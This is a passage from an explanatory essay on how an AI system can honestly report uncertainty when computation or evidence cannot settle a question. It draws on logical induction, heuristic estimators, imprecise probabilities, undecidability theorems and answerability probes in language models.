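Garrabrant and colleagues also construct a market that meets the criterion. Each day their algorithm adds traders to a growing pool, then searches for prices at which the pool as a whole can make almost no profit. The algorithm is computable, but they don't intend it for practical use. It has to simulate an ever-longer list of trading programs, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on a particular question. No program can calculate in advance how long the market will take to give a particular theorem a high price, because such a program could decide which statements are provable, which is as impossible as solving the halting problem.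 The guarantees also concern only the long run. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still satisfy the criterion, so meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee that a system's answer to one question on one day is reasonable.

Logical induction is therefore more useful as a standard than as a method. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as a precise account of how an agent with limited computing power can update its confidence while proofs are still coming in. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) covers not only beliefs but also choices, such as whether to take a bet on a digit of pi. Its agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follows the ones that lead to the rewards they predict.

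Researchers can run a small version of the trader test on language models. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) limits each trader to a few related claims, such as a statement and its negation, because checking all of a model's probabilities against one another is NP-complete. The models tested were small by current standards, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their probabilities were nearly consistent when the questions all used one format. But when traders compared answers across formats, or compared a claim with its negation, they could make guaranteed profits of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. The problem was worst when the largest model was unsure of the facts.

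Training against such traders removed most of the inconsistency between claims and their negations. At 7 billion parameters, though, near-perfect consistency came with near-total confidence on most questions. Consistency is worth testing, but it can't replace calibration, because a model that is certain the 10^100th digit of pi is 7, and assigns zero probability to the other nine digits, is perfectly consistent.

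### Estimates from heuristic arguments

Assigning a 10 per cent probability to each possible digit of pi rests on the assumption that the digits have no exploitable pattern. Mathematicians were confident, without proof, that every digit appears equally often in the long run. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, discusses Timothy Gowers's explanation for this confidence. If 3 made up 11 per cent of pi's digits instead of 10, it would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers's principle is that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason, and there is no sign of any reason for pi to favour a digit.

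Arguments like this can also produce numbers. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) by default estimate the probability that A and B are both true by multiplying their estimated probabilities, if nothing is known about how A and B are related. For example, twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is about 1/(ln N)². That suggests about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Since this total grows without limit as N increases, the argument supports the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, though it doesn't prove it.

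The same method can fail badly. Applied to x and x + 1, it predicts as many pairs of primes that differ by 1 as twin primes, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30 per cent. Christiano and colleagues stress that the calculated probabilities cover only chance, not the possibility that someone will notice a relationship the argument missed. A model that bases a number on a heuristic argument should therefore state the assumption along with the number.

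They also apply the method to SHA-256, a widely used hash function, and ask whether any 256-bit input produces an output of 256 zeros. Nobody can check all 2^256 inputs. But if the outputs behave like independent random strings, the probability that at least one is all zeros is

1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 per cent.

A model that replied "nobody can know" would be leaving out something useful, while a flat "yes" would claim too much.

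A program that checks proofs returns true, false or a question mark, and it stays at the question mark until someone supplies a valid proof or disproof. Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator" that always gives a best guess and revises it as arguments come in. They list six properties it should have, and they knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further condition, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If a model can predict that its estimate is too low, it should raise the estimate now.

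The Alignment Research Center has also turned Gowers's principle into a conjecture about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. It concerns a reversible circuit, whose output always determines its input, that maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits. In this circuit, no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of the 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros would have a chance of about 2^−n of giving such an output, and the chance that none did would be about e^(−2^n). With n = 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, each with one chance in 32, and the odds against all of them missing are around 100 trillion to one.

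Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, the final zeros all become ones. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such reason, which a fast program can check. More precisely, there is an efficient checker that accepts some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts no explanation for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that "no" answers to problems in NP are always as easy to check as "yes" answers. Most complexity theorists doubt that claim.

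If the conjecture is true, a system that reports an astonishing pattern in such a circuit could give a reason for it that others can check, even if it can't give a full proof. But there can be a reason that no one is able to find. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer learns nothing from its code beyond how it behaves. An estimator studying that code would be in much the same position as an eavesdropper studying ciphertext. The piece describes a subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, who might put 50 per cent on the trillionth digit of pi being even.

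*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests defining honesty in a similar way. The aim is to guarantee that a system gives its best guess on questions where nobody can guarantee a correct answer. As a first attempt, the agenda proposes that no small circuit should do much better than chance at telling the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones. The intuition is that if a quick test could expose the mistakes, the system could have used the test itself. If a model lacks the key, its best guess of YES about the page-long letter should pass, since no quick test would reveal whether it was wrong. The same guess would fail if it came from a model with the key, because that model could decrypt the letter.

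### Partial answers

Sometimes a model can prove part of an answer. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest round trip through 50,000 towns. A program might quickly find a route of 104,000 km, and a separate calculation might prove that no route is shorter than 100,000 km. The model can then say that this route is at most 4 per cent longer than the shortest one, even though it can't identify the shortest one.

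Sampling can give a good approximation. The Alignment Research Center uses the example of estimating what fraction of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. A model that can run code could factor 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and its estimate would be within about one percentage point of the true fraction 95% of the time. But a sample of that size would probably miss anything that happens only once in a million cases. This matters to the Center because it wants to estimate how often an AI system would fail catastrophically, even if the system has never done so in testing. The Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how its work in 2025 turned towards methods that outperform random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks.

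If a single probability would be too precise, a model can give a range. If the friend's emails had been harder to interpret, "somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent" might have been a better answer than 70. Dragonevskiy counts wide ranges as honest ignorance as long as it is possible to pick one probability from each range so that they are all consistent with each other.

The user may also have a candidate answer for the model to check. If the user finds a possible key to the page-long letter, the model can try it, and a page of readable English would be overwhelming evidence that the key is right. A possible key to the three-letter message proves nothing unless it comes from a reliable source, because one key gives YES and another gives NAY. The model can't check a suggested value for the 10^100th digit of pi, because no known way of checking it is much faster than computing the digit.

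### What a full reply contains

A good reply identifies exactly what is unknown, since the user may be able to make use of the rest. It explains why, because the reason determines what could help. It gives the best estimate and says where the estimate comes from, so that nobody mistakes a guess based on emails for a successful decryption. Finally, it says what would settle the question. For the page-long letter, a reply might read:

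> I can't read this letter without the key. You said the key is random and 128 bits long, and trying every possibility would take around ten trillion years. Based on your friend's earlier emails, I think a yes is about 70 per cent likely, but the encrypted letter doesn't change that estimate. If your friend sends you the key, I can decrypt the letter straight away.

For the three-letter message, the model would say instead that no amount of computing power could help, because every three-letter word has a key that turns KBT into it. It should also tell the user to ask the friend for the key.

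For pi, the reply might be:

> I don't know the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, and as far as I'm aware nobody does. It has a definite value, but every known method would need something like 10^100 steps, more than any computer could perform. I know of no reason to favour one digit over another, so I give each a 10 per cent chance. Finding the digit would require a much faster method, not just a faster computer.

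Many users will want less than this. "Nobody knows, it would take far too long to compute" is fine for someone who asks about pi in passing. If the user needs a digit for a game, "7, but that's a pure guess" is also honest, because the AI doesn't present the digit as calculated.

When a model thinks it could work out the answer itself given more time, the hardest part of its reply to get right may be saying what would settle the question. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model greatly overestimated its ability to resolve them, but it was meaningfully good at ranking them by how promising they were. A mathematician with a list of open problems should probably give more weight to the model's advice about which one to try first than to its claim that it can probably prove one.

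## What should an AI say when the evidence cannot settle the question?

The evidence for what the youngest potter in Ur ate on the summer solstice in 2000 BC is missing, so more computing power would not reveal it. A model asked about the meal can give a single probability, give a range of probabilities, or suspend judgement. Each reply has serious defenders in philosophy, and each can mislead a user.

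### How evidence leaves a question open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* starts with a shopping example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out more than five oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, so the number of oranges is underdetermined.

In science, evidence sometimes cannot settle which of two whole theories is true. Isaac Newton realised that his laws of motion and gravity predict the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this a standard example of rival theories that no possible evidence could decide between.

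The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed a different difficulty in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis predicts nothing until scientists combine it with background assumptions, such as assumptions about their instruments. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't identify which. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. This led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but this time the theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit. W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point to all knowledge. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none could be wrong about the houses, on the wrong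 street, or hallucinating.

Archaeologists face Duhem's problem too. Suppose they excavate the potter's house and find no fish bones. This counts against a fish dinner only if they have the right house, bones survive in that soil, and nobody threw the scraps to a dog.

Larry Laudan objected that many writers exaggerate the consequences of underdetermination. Several responses to a failed prediction may be logically possible, he argued, but they aren't all equally reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that standards of reasonableness are themselves beliefs that people can revise, so Laudan can't take them for granted. Philosophers are still working on how far qualities such as simplicity can decide between rival theories, and *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (Tulodziecki, 2025) examines this in cases from scientific practice.

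Laudan's warning is the more useful one for an AI answering ordinary questions. The potter is more likely to have eaten barley bread than potatoes, even though an unknown ship could conceivably have brought potatoes across the Atlantic in time for dinner. A model that hedged because all our experiences might be a dream would have to hedge about everything.

### Missing for now or gone for good

In 2005 the philosopher Derek Turner predicted that scientists would probably never know the colours of the dinosaurs. His *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015) describes how this prediction failed. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, tiny structures that contain pigment and whose shape is related to colour. Two years later another team inferred that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

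Turner still thinks the colours were underdetermined before 2008. His definition requires that the rival hypotheses fit the current evidence equally well, that they are about equally simple and explanatory, and that background knowledge gives some reason to think no future evidence will separate them. What scientists knew about fossils gave them such a reason, but that reason was wrong.

Turner distinguishes betting that existing methods won't answer a question from betting that no future method will. The first bet would have been right about dinosaur colours, which nobody has ever worked out using the methods available before 2008. But he doesn't think people should avoid the second kind altogether. He considers it safe to bet that nobody will find out whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago, or exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid hit. Researchers need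 bets like these to decide what isn't worth studying.

Charles Sanders Peirce was more hopeful. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he considered facts of history "forgotten never to be recovered" and replied that nobody could be sure a clear question would stay unanswered if people investigated it long enough. He pointed out that people had recently learned what stars are made of. But starlight still reaches Earth, whereas a meal may leave no trace. Turner cites Elliott Sober's example of a ball dropped from the rim of a bowl. The ball comes to rest at the bottom wherever it started, so its final position doesn't show where it was released.

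A model needs a specific reason to predict that a question will stay open, because how much information a process destroys is an empirical matter. If a user asks what a potter ate on a particular day, the model could say that no known evidence records the meal, and that none is likely to turn up because one person's dinner rarely leaves traces that can be dated to the day. This is a stronger claim than "I don't know", and giving the reason lets the user judge it.

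### Giving one probability

The principle of indifference is the traditional way to assign probabilities under ignorance. If the evidence gives no more reason to believe one possibility than another, the two should have equal probabilities. The principle always yields a number, which a user can compare with other numbers or use in a decision. It works well for a distant digit of pi, which has ten obvious possibilities.

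The potter's meal has no obvious list of possibilities, and the probability the principle gives fish depends on how we list them, even though the evidence stays the same. If the options for the main food are "fish" and "not fish", fish gets 50 per cent. If they are fish, bread, dates and nothing, it gets 25 per cent. If the list names six kinds of fish separately, alongside bread, dates and nothing, fish gets six chances in nine, or 67 per cent.

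Van Fraassen's cube factory shows that the trouble can arise even without a careless list. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and nothing else is known about their sizes. The probability that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less depends on which measurement the principle treats as evenly distributed.

| Measurement | All cubes | Cubes with sides up to 1 cm | Probability |
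|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of one face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

A cube has a side of at most 1 cm if and only if its volume is at most 1 cm³, so the two probabilities should be equal. Someone who put them at 50% and 12.5% could pay 50 cents for a $1 bet that the side is at most 1 cm and sell a $1 bet that the volume is at most 1 cm³ for 12.5 cents. Either both bets pay out or neither does, so this person is certain to lose 37.5 cents.

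Scientists can run into the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions two quantities used to describe clouds: how long ice stays in them and how fast it falls. These are inversely related, so spreading probability evenly over one spreads it unevenly over the other.

The principle of indifference still has defenders. Roger White argued that the evidence in these puzzles isn't really symmetrical, so the principle doesn't apply to them. Novack also defends the principle in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, but thinks White's defence relies on false premises. A more recent paper, *How to be indifferent*, offers two guides for dealing with rival ways of dividing the possibilities.

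An AI can often avoid the dispute, because it usually knows more than someone outside the cube factory does. If it knows how often people in Ur ate fish, it can base its estimate on that. If it has nothing better to go on than treating some possibilities as equally likely, it should say which ones.

### Giving a range

A single probability also may not show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, and another has an unknown bias and no record of past tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss might reasonably be 50 per cent for both, though there is far more evidence about the first coin.

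Defenders of imprecise probabilities represent an opinion by a set of probabilities rather than a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion that fits the evidence. They all say 50 per cent for the tested coin, but their answers for the untested one range from 0 to 100 per cent.

The width of the range can measure how far the evidence leaves a question open. Suppose that what archaeologists know about diets in Ur puts the probability that the potter ate fish between 20 and 60 per cent. The evidence then supports "fish" to degree 0.2 and "no fish" to degree 0.4, the lowest probability that any committee member gives to each. The part that supports neither is

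1 − (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.4.

For any single probability, this remainder is zero.

People who prefer single probabilities reply that the coins still differ in how much new evidence would change each estimate. If every possible bias starts out equally likely, one head raises the estimate for the untested coin from 50 to 67 per cent. For a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, another head raises the estimate only to about 50.5 per cent. This difference represents the weight of evidence, but the user sees it only if the model mentions it.

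Ranges can also account for choices that no single probability can. In a puzzle published by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think blue is less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. If people treat the probability of blue as a range from 0 to 2/3, both choices make sense as a preference for known odds. Some economists instead attribute the choices to a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has an advantage.

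A strange effect called dilation is one of the main objections to ranges. In White's version, an acquaintance knows whether a claim X is true, and a player has no idea. The acquaintance takes a fair coin and writes the true statement, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The acquaintance then hides from the player which side is heads and tosses the coin, which lands with "X" showing.

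Before seeing "X" come up, the player gave heads a probability of 50 per cent. But "X" is on the heads side only if X is true, so the probability of heads is now the probability of X, which for this player is anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Seeing "not X" would have had the same effect, so the player knew before looking that a precise opinion would become a completely vague one.

The usual reply is to imagine several players, each with a different precise opinion about X. They would all begin at 50 per cent and disagree about heads once they saw the coin, and none of them would have made a mistake. A range represents the same disagreement within one person. That seems a reasonable defence, but users may still find it odd to give an AI more information and get a vaguer answer, so the AI should explain why.

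A more practical defect of a range from 0 to 100 per cent is that evidence can't narrow it. Suppose excavators find a clue that is nine times as likely if the potter ate fish as if the potter didn't. A range of 10 to 90 per cent would become roughly 50 to 99. But committee members who started at 0 or 100 stay there, and the others still cover every value in between, so the range remains 0 to 100. Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory, accepted this result and recommended starting with a slightly narrower range for practical problems.

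Adam Elga argued in 2010 that using ranges of probabilities also leads to bad decisions. In his example, someone is about to be offered two bets, one after the other, on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. But if the probability of heads could be anything, the expected value of each bet runs from −$10 to $15, so the person might refuse both. Elga claimed that no decision rule for ranges could forbid this. Other philosophers found rules that do, as he acknowledged in an erratum, but those rules give odd advice in other cases. An AI adviser that knows about both bets can avoid missing the $5 by evaluating them together.

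### Suspending judgement

Elga has another example in which both single probabilities and ranges look forced. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Many people would prefer not to bet on this at all. A single probability doesn't allow for that preference, because if one side of a bet has a negative expected value, the other side has a positive one. Some defenders of single probabilities say that choosing 50 per cent is a way of suspending judgement, but someone with strong evidence that a coin is fair would also choose 50 per cent for heads.

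Someone who has never heard of the potter has no opinion about the meal, but hasn't suspended judgement about it either. Jane Friedman therefore argued in 2013 that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question, not just the lack of a belief. She later argued that anyone with this attitude is also inquiring, at least in the weak sense of keeping the question open for a later answer.

Avery Archer objected in 2019 that a person can withhold belief for lack of evidence and also stop inquiring because they think the question is unanswerable. This describes a sensible archaeologist's attitude to the potter's meal well. The archaeologist can reach a considered conclusion about whether to keep looking without answering "What did the potter eat?" Friedman's account fits better when the evidence is missing only for now. An AI that answers "I can't judge" should therefore add whether further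 inquiry is likely to help, so that the user knows whether to wait.

Suspending judgement can also hide useful knowledge. "I can't say what the potter ate" leaves out that barley was a staple in southern Mesopotamia, and that potatoes, maize and tomatoes come from the Americas and didn't reach the region until more than three thousand years later. Suspending judgement applies to particular questions, so a model can suspend judgement about whether the potter had fish and still say confidently that the potter had no potatoes.

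### When the user has to act

Suppose a builder asks an AI whether an unrecorded ancient grave lies under a building plot. A survey would cost £2,000 and would avoid a delay costing £50,000 if there is a grave. On average, the survey pays for itself if the probability of a grave is above 2,000/50,000, or 4 per cent.

If finds on neighbouring plots suggest a probability between 10 and 30 per cent, the builder should pay for the survey, and nobody needs to agree on a more precise number. Saying only that the evidence can't settle whether there is a grave would be true but leave out that advice. If the range is 1 to 10 per cent, it includes the threshold above which the survey is worth paying for. An answer of 5 per cent would favour the survey, but the builder wouldn't know that an equally reasonable reading of the evidence favours skipping it. Giving the range is more honest, and the model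 can add that the choice depends on how much risk the builder can bear.

A single probability is most useful when there is good evidence for it, such as a long record of similar cases, or when the user has to have one number and understands how rough it is. If nothing depends on the answer, a short description may be better than any number. For someone preparing a museum display about the potter, a good reply might be:

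> Nobody knows what this potter ate that day, and I doubt anyone will find out, because a single meal rarely leaves a trace. Barley bread or porridge is a good guess, since barley was a staple in the region. Fish and dates are also plausible. Potatoes, maize and tomatoes would be wrong, because they came from the Americas much later. I'd show barley bread and label it as a typical meal.

### When people disagree about whether there is a fact

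The question of what the potter ate has an answer. With some other questions, people disagree about both the answer and whether there is one. Some philosophers think that "torture is wrong" states a fact, while others think it expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false.

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe learns only from statements that are true or false, so its training data record a contested claim as something a person said. For example, philosophers who disagree about morality can still agree that someone said "torture is wrong".

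Evidence can still settle some disputes. The Predictor should give a negligible probability to the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data.

A user who asks "Is torture wrong?" wants to know whether it is wrong, but counting the sources that say so would only measure opinion. The design also requires the system to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever a source asserts X. Somebody must therefore decide which sentences assert something that can be true, and philosophers disagree about whether moral sentences do. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy guarantees to claims with a definite truth value, and they say that even if moral claims have one, the system isn't guaranteed to converge on the moral truth.

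A probability of 50 per cent would be especially confusing here, because it could mean either that the arguments on each side are equally strong or that there may be no fact to establish. An AI can avoid the confusion by saying which it means. It can also report the factual parts of the dispute, such as what torture does to its victims, with whatever confidence the evidence supports.

The evidence cannot settle whether an AI system is conscious. Some philosophers think there is a definite answer that no existing test can reveal, and others think the concept of consciousness is too unclear for there to be one. A model's claim to be conscious would be weak evidence, because the model learned to write from people who constantly describe their experiences. Anthropic gives a similar reason in its constitution for not counting Claude's reports of consciousness as evidence, and describes Claude's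 moral status as uncertain. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models not to claim confidently that they have or lack subjective experience, and to say, if pressed, that the matter is debated. Both companies are in effect asking their models to suspend judgement, but a model that does so can still tell a curious user what the debate is about, including whether the question has a definite answer.

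## How can a model recognise that a question is out of reach?

Ideally, a model would check every question before starting on it and separate the ones it can answer from the ones it can't, but no program can do this perfectly. For example, a simple system might only answer questions of the form "Will this program ever stop?" by running the program and answering yes if it stops. If the program never stops, the system keeps running and never answers. A perfect check on which questions this system can answer would therefore also show which programs stop. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

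Allowing a model to abstain removes part of the difficulty. No checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt. The proof uses a contrary program that does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts about it. If the checker may also answer "don't know", and the contrary program halts when it gets that answer, the checker has made no false prediction.

| Checker's reply | What the contrary program does | Result |
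|---|---|---|
| "It stops" | Runs forever | False claim |
| "It runs forever" | Stops | False claim |
| "Don't know" | Stops | No false claim |

The checker can avoid a false claim by replying "don't know", so there is no contradiction. The contrary program then stops, but the checker can never report this. Anyone else who knows that the checker always replies and never makes a false claim can tell from the table that the program stops.

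### What an infallible system must leave unanswered

Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the FORC 2026 conference on responsible computing, turn this argument into a theorem about AI systems. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A system is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof or because of experience.
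- A system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. It covers checking whether programs always stop, planning a series of moves, and finding out whether a route connects two points in a network.

The proof uses a more elaborate contrary program to cover systems that sometimes fail to reply. This program takes two inputs: another program P, and a supposed transcript of the system's work on P. If the transcript is genuine and clears P, meaning it concludes that P always stops, the contrary program runs P on the same two inputs and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise it stops at once. If the system is accurate, the contrary program always stops, because it only runs programs that the system has correctly cleared. But if the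 system cleared the contrary program itself, running that program on its own code and the transcript of that clearance would produce an output that differs from itself, which is impossible. An accurate system therefore never clears the contrary program, although people who trust the system can prove in a few lines that the program always stops.

A time limit doesn't avoid the problem. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program with a short proof that it won't stop within T steps. An accurate system must answer "don't know" about this program unless it works for almost T steps. If T is 10^100, no computer could run that long, yet a person who trusts the system can learn the answer from the short proof. Relaxing the standard of accuracy doesn't help much either. Even if a system's stated probabilities only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth, and the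 system always finishes, it will always abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

The person's proof assumes that the system is accurate, and without that assumption the person may not know the answer either. The system can't use the same proof, because if it reasoned that it was accurate, concluded that the contrary program always stops, and announced this, it would no longer be accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human minds are generally superior to machines. John Lucas and Roger Penrose did argue this from related results, and a common objection is that people can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

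The theorem also concerns the worst case. Its examples are all programs that refer to the system's own code, and users seldom ask about such programs. Developers could train a new system to handle the old system's contrary program, but the new system would have a contrary program of its own. An honest AI must therefore sometimes say "don't know" even when someone else can easily find the answer. This is one more reason for it not to turn "I can't tell" into "nobody can tell".

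### Confirming knowledge and giving up

Self-reference causes trouble even for questions that a more specialised system always gets right. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who can have two chemotherapy treatments, which may deliver the drug at different rates. How long should she have each treatment to get the full dose in the shortest total time? She should have only the faster one, or any mixture if the rates are equal, since every mixture then takes the same time.

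The difficulty is that the same rate can have many descriptions. "One half", "0.5" and a program that prints closer and closer approximations to 0.5 all describe the same number. Bastounis and colleagues call reasoning consistent if it answers equivalent questions correctly however they are worded.

In a simplified version of their example, the second rate is fixed at one half and the first varies. If each problem has only one wording, a specialised system can always answer correctly. It memorises the wording of the single tied case, and in every other case it calculates the first rate more and more precisely until it is clear which treatment is faster.

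A general system that accepts every wording and always answers will get some questions wrong. Someone with its code can write a question in which a program gives the first rate. The program prints approximations to one half while running a copy of the system on the same question. As soon as the copy recommends a treatment plan, the program shifts its later approximations slightly so that a different plan is better. The system gives the same recommendation as its copy, so it is wrong no matter how much time and memory it has. Bastounis and colleagues prove that every such system fails on infinitely many questions. If the system is written in MATLAB, they can write down a failing question at most about 3,300 characters longer than its code.

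Their remedy is to give the system M minutes to think. If it can establish within that time which treatment is faster, it says "I know" and gives the answer with a proof. Otherwise it says "I don't know". With enough time, it says "I know" in every case except a tie. If the rates are equal, no extra precision will separate them, so it says "I don't know" for every M.

This gives a precise sense in which a system can recognise what it knows. Let K(q) be 1 if the system would eventually answer question q and 0 if it never would, and let K_M(q) be 1 if it answers within M minutes. Then

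K_M(q) never falls as M grows, and K(q) is the limit of K_M(q).

Bastounis and colleagues call K the "I don't know" function and prove that in their example no program can compute it without something like the time limit M. A program can compute K_M, but only a value of 1 is final, since a 0 might become a 1 with more time. After ten minutes without success, the system can't tell whether the rates are equal or an eleventh minute would have been enough. An honest system should therefore say "I haven't worked this out in ten minutes" rather than make the stronger claim "I can't work this out".

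Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no randomised checker can spot the general system's errors with more than 50 per cent probability on every input. They conclude that such an AI can't be "almost sure". This limit applies only to guarantees that cover every input, including trick questions. A system can still be right on 95 per cent of the ordinary questions on which it claims to be 95 per cent sure. It is also unclear how far the paradox applies to language models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses the paradox to argue for teaching models to abstain, but does not apply the theorem to them directly, because the paper doesn't claim that current models reason consistently in the sense the theorem requires.

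### Judging a single question

Most questions that users ask have nothing to do with an AI's own code, but it is still hard to prove that any one of them is out of reach. Complexity theory measures how the work grows over infinitely many inputs, but for any single question with a definite answer, some very short program prints that answer immediately. For example, someone could write ten one-line programs, each printing a different digit, and one of them would correctly print the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. Nobody knows which one, but because it exists, no theorem could show that there is no fast, correct program.

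The one-time pad is provably secure because an attacker lacks the information needed to recover the message, however much computing time they have. Everyday ciphers have no such proof, so an AI has to use the type of question and failed attempts to judge whether breaking one is out of reach.

The type of question can be strong evidence that it is out of reach. If a letter is encrypted using a well-studied cipher with a random 256-bit key, cryptographers' years of failed attacks on the cipher are a better reason to call the letter unreadable than anything the AI could learn by trying a few keys. But questions that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty. Finding the 10^100th decimal digit of pi seems hopeless, but finding the same digit of 1/7 takes only a moment. The decimals of 1/7 repeat the six digits 142857, and dividing 10^100 by 6 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is the fourth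 of those digits, 8.

How much a failed attempt proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose an AI thinks there is an even chance that a puzzle has a solution within its reach, and that an hour's search would find such a solution 90 per cent of the time. If the search fails, the probability that a solution is within reach drops to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 per cent.

Suppose a question is as likely as not to be within reach, and that if it is, a search has a 30 per cent chance of finding the answer. If the search fails, the probability that the question is within reach is still about 41 per cent. An AI that overrates its own searches will therefore be too quick to decide that a question is out of reach. This is a realistic danger, since ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its ability to resolve conjectures in geometric analysis.

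### Signals inside language models

Language models may also detect the type of a question without explicit reasoning. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a question is answerable. They often measure its success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unanswerable question than to a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

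In an early study, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model to label what was knowable. They searched Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended for places where a small model, LLaMA 7B, was unsure of the next token (a word or part of a word). If LLaMA 65B was confident at the same place, they treated the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. If the larger model was about as unsure, they treated the uncertainty as something close to chance. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

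A probe on the small model predicted the larger model's confidence with an AUROC of 0.93 on tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely options. The small model's entropy alone gave an AUROC of 0.54. The probe also worked on text unlike its training data, with an AUROC of 0.79 on code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites. These results excluded borderline cases. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy fell from the mid-80s to about 75 per cent.

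They also tried a method that needed no larger model. They put a possible next token into the prompt and checked whether the small model then repeated it, expecting a model that lacks a fact to copy a hint. This gave an AUROC of about 0.7 with LLaMA 7B but did little better than chance with the Pythia models.

"Knowable" in this study means roughly "known to a larger model". Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model has gaps of its own. It would probably be unsure about the 10^100th digit of pi, an obscure birthday it never learned, and how a novelist will end a sentence, so the method would give all three the same label.

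Later researchers used questions with explicit labels. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a passage and a question that the passage might or might not answer. They averaged the activations for each kind of question and took the difference:

v = average activation (unanswerable) − average activation (answerable).

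This produces one candidate direction v for each layer and each position in the text that the researchers examined. They added each candidate to the model's activations and kept the one that did most to make the model abstain. To classify a new question, they measured how far the model's activations on that question pointed along the chosen direction.

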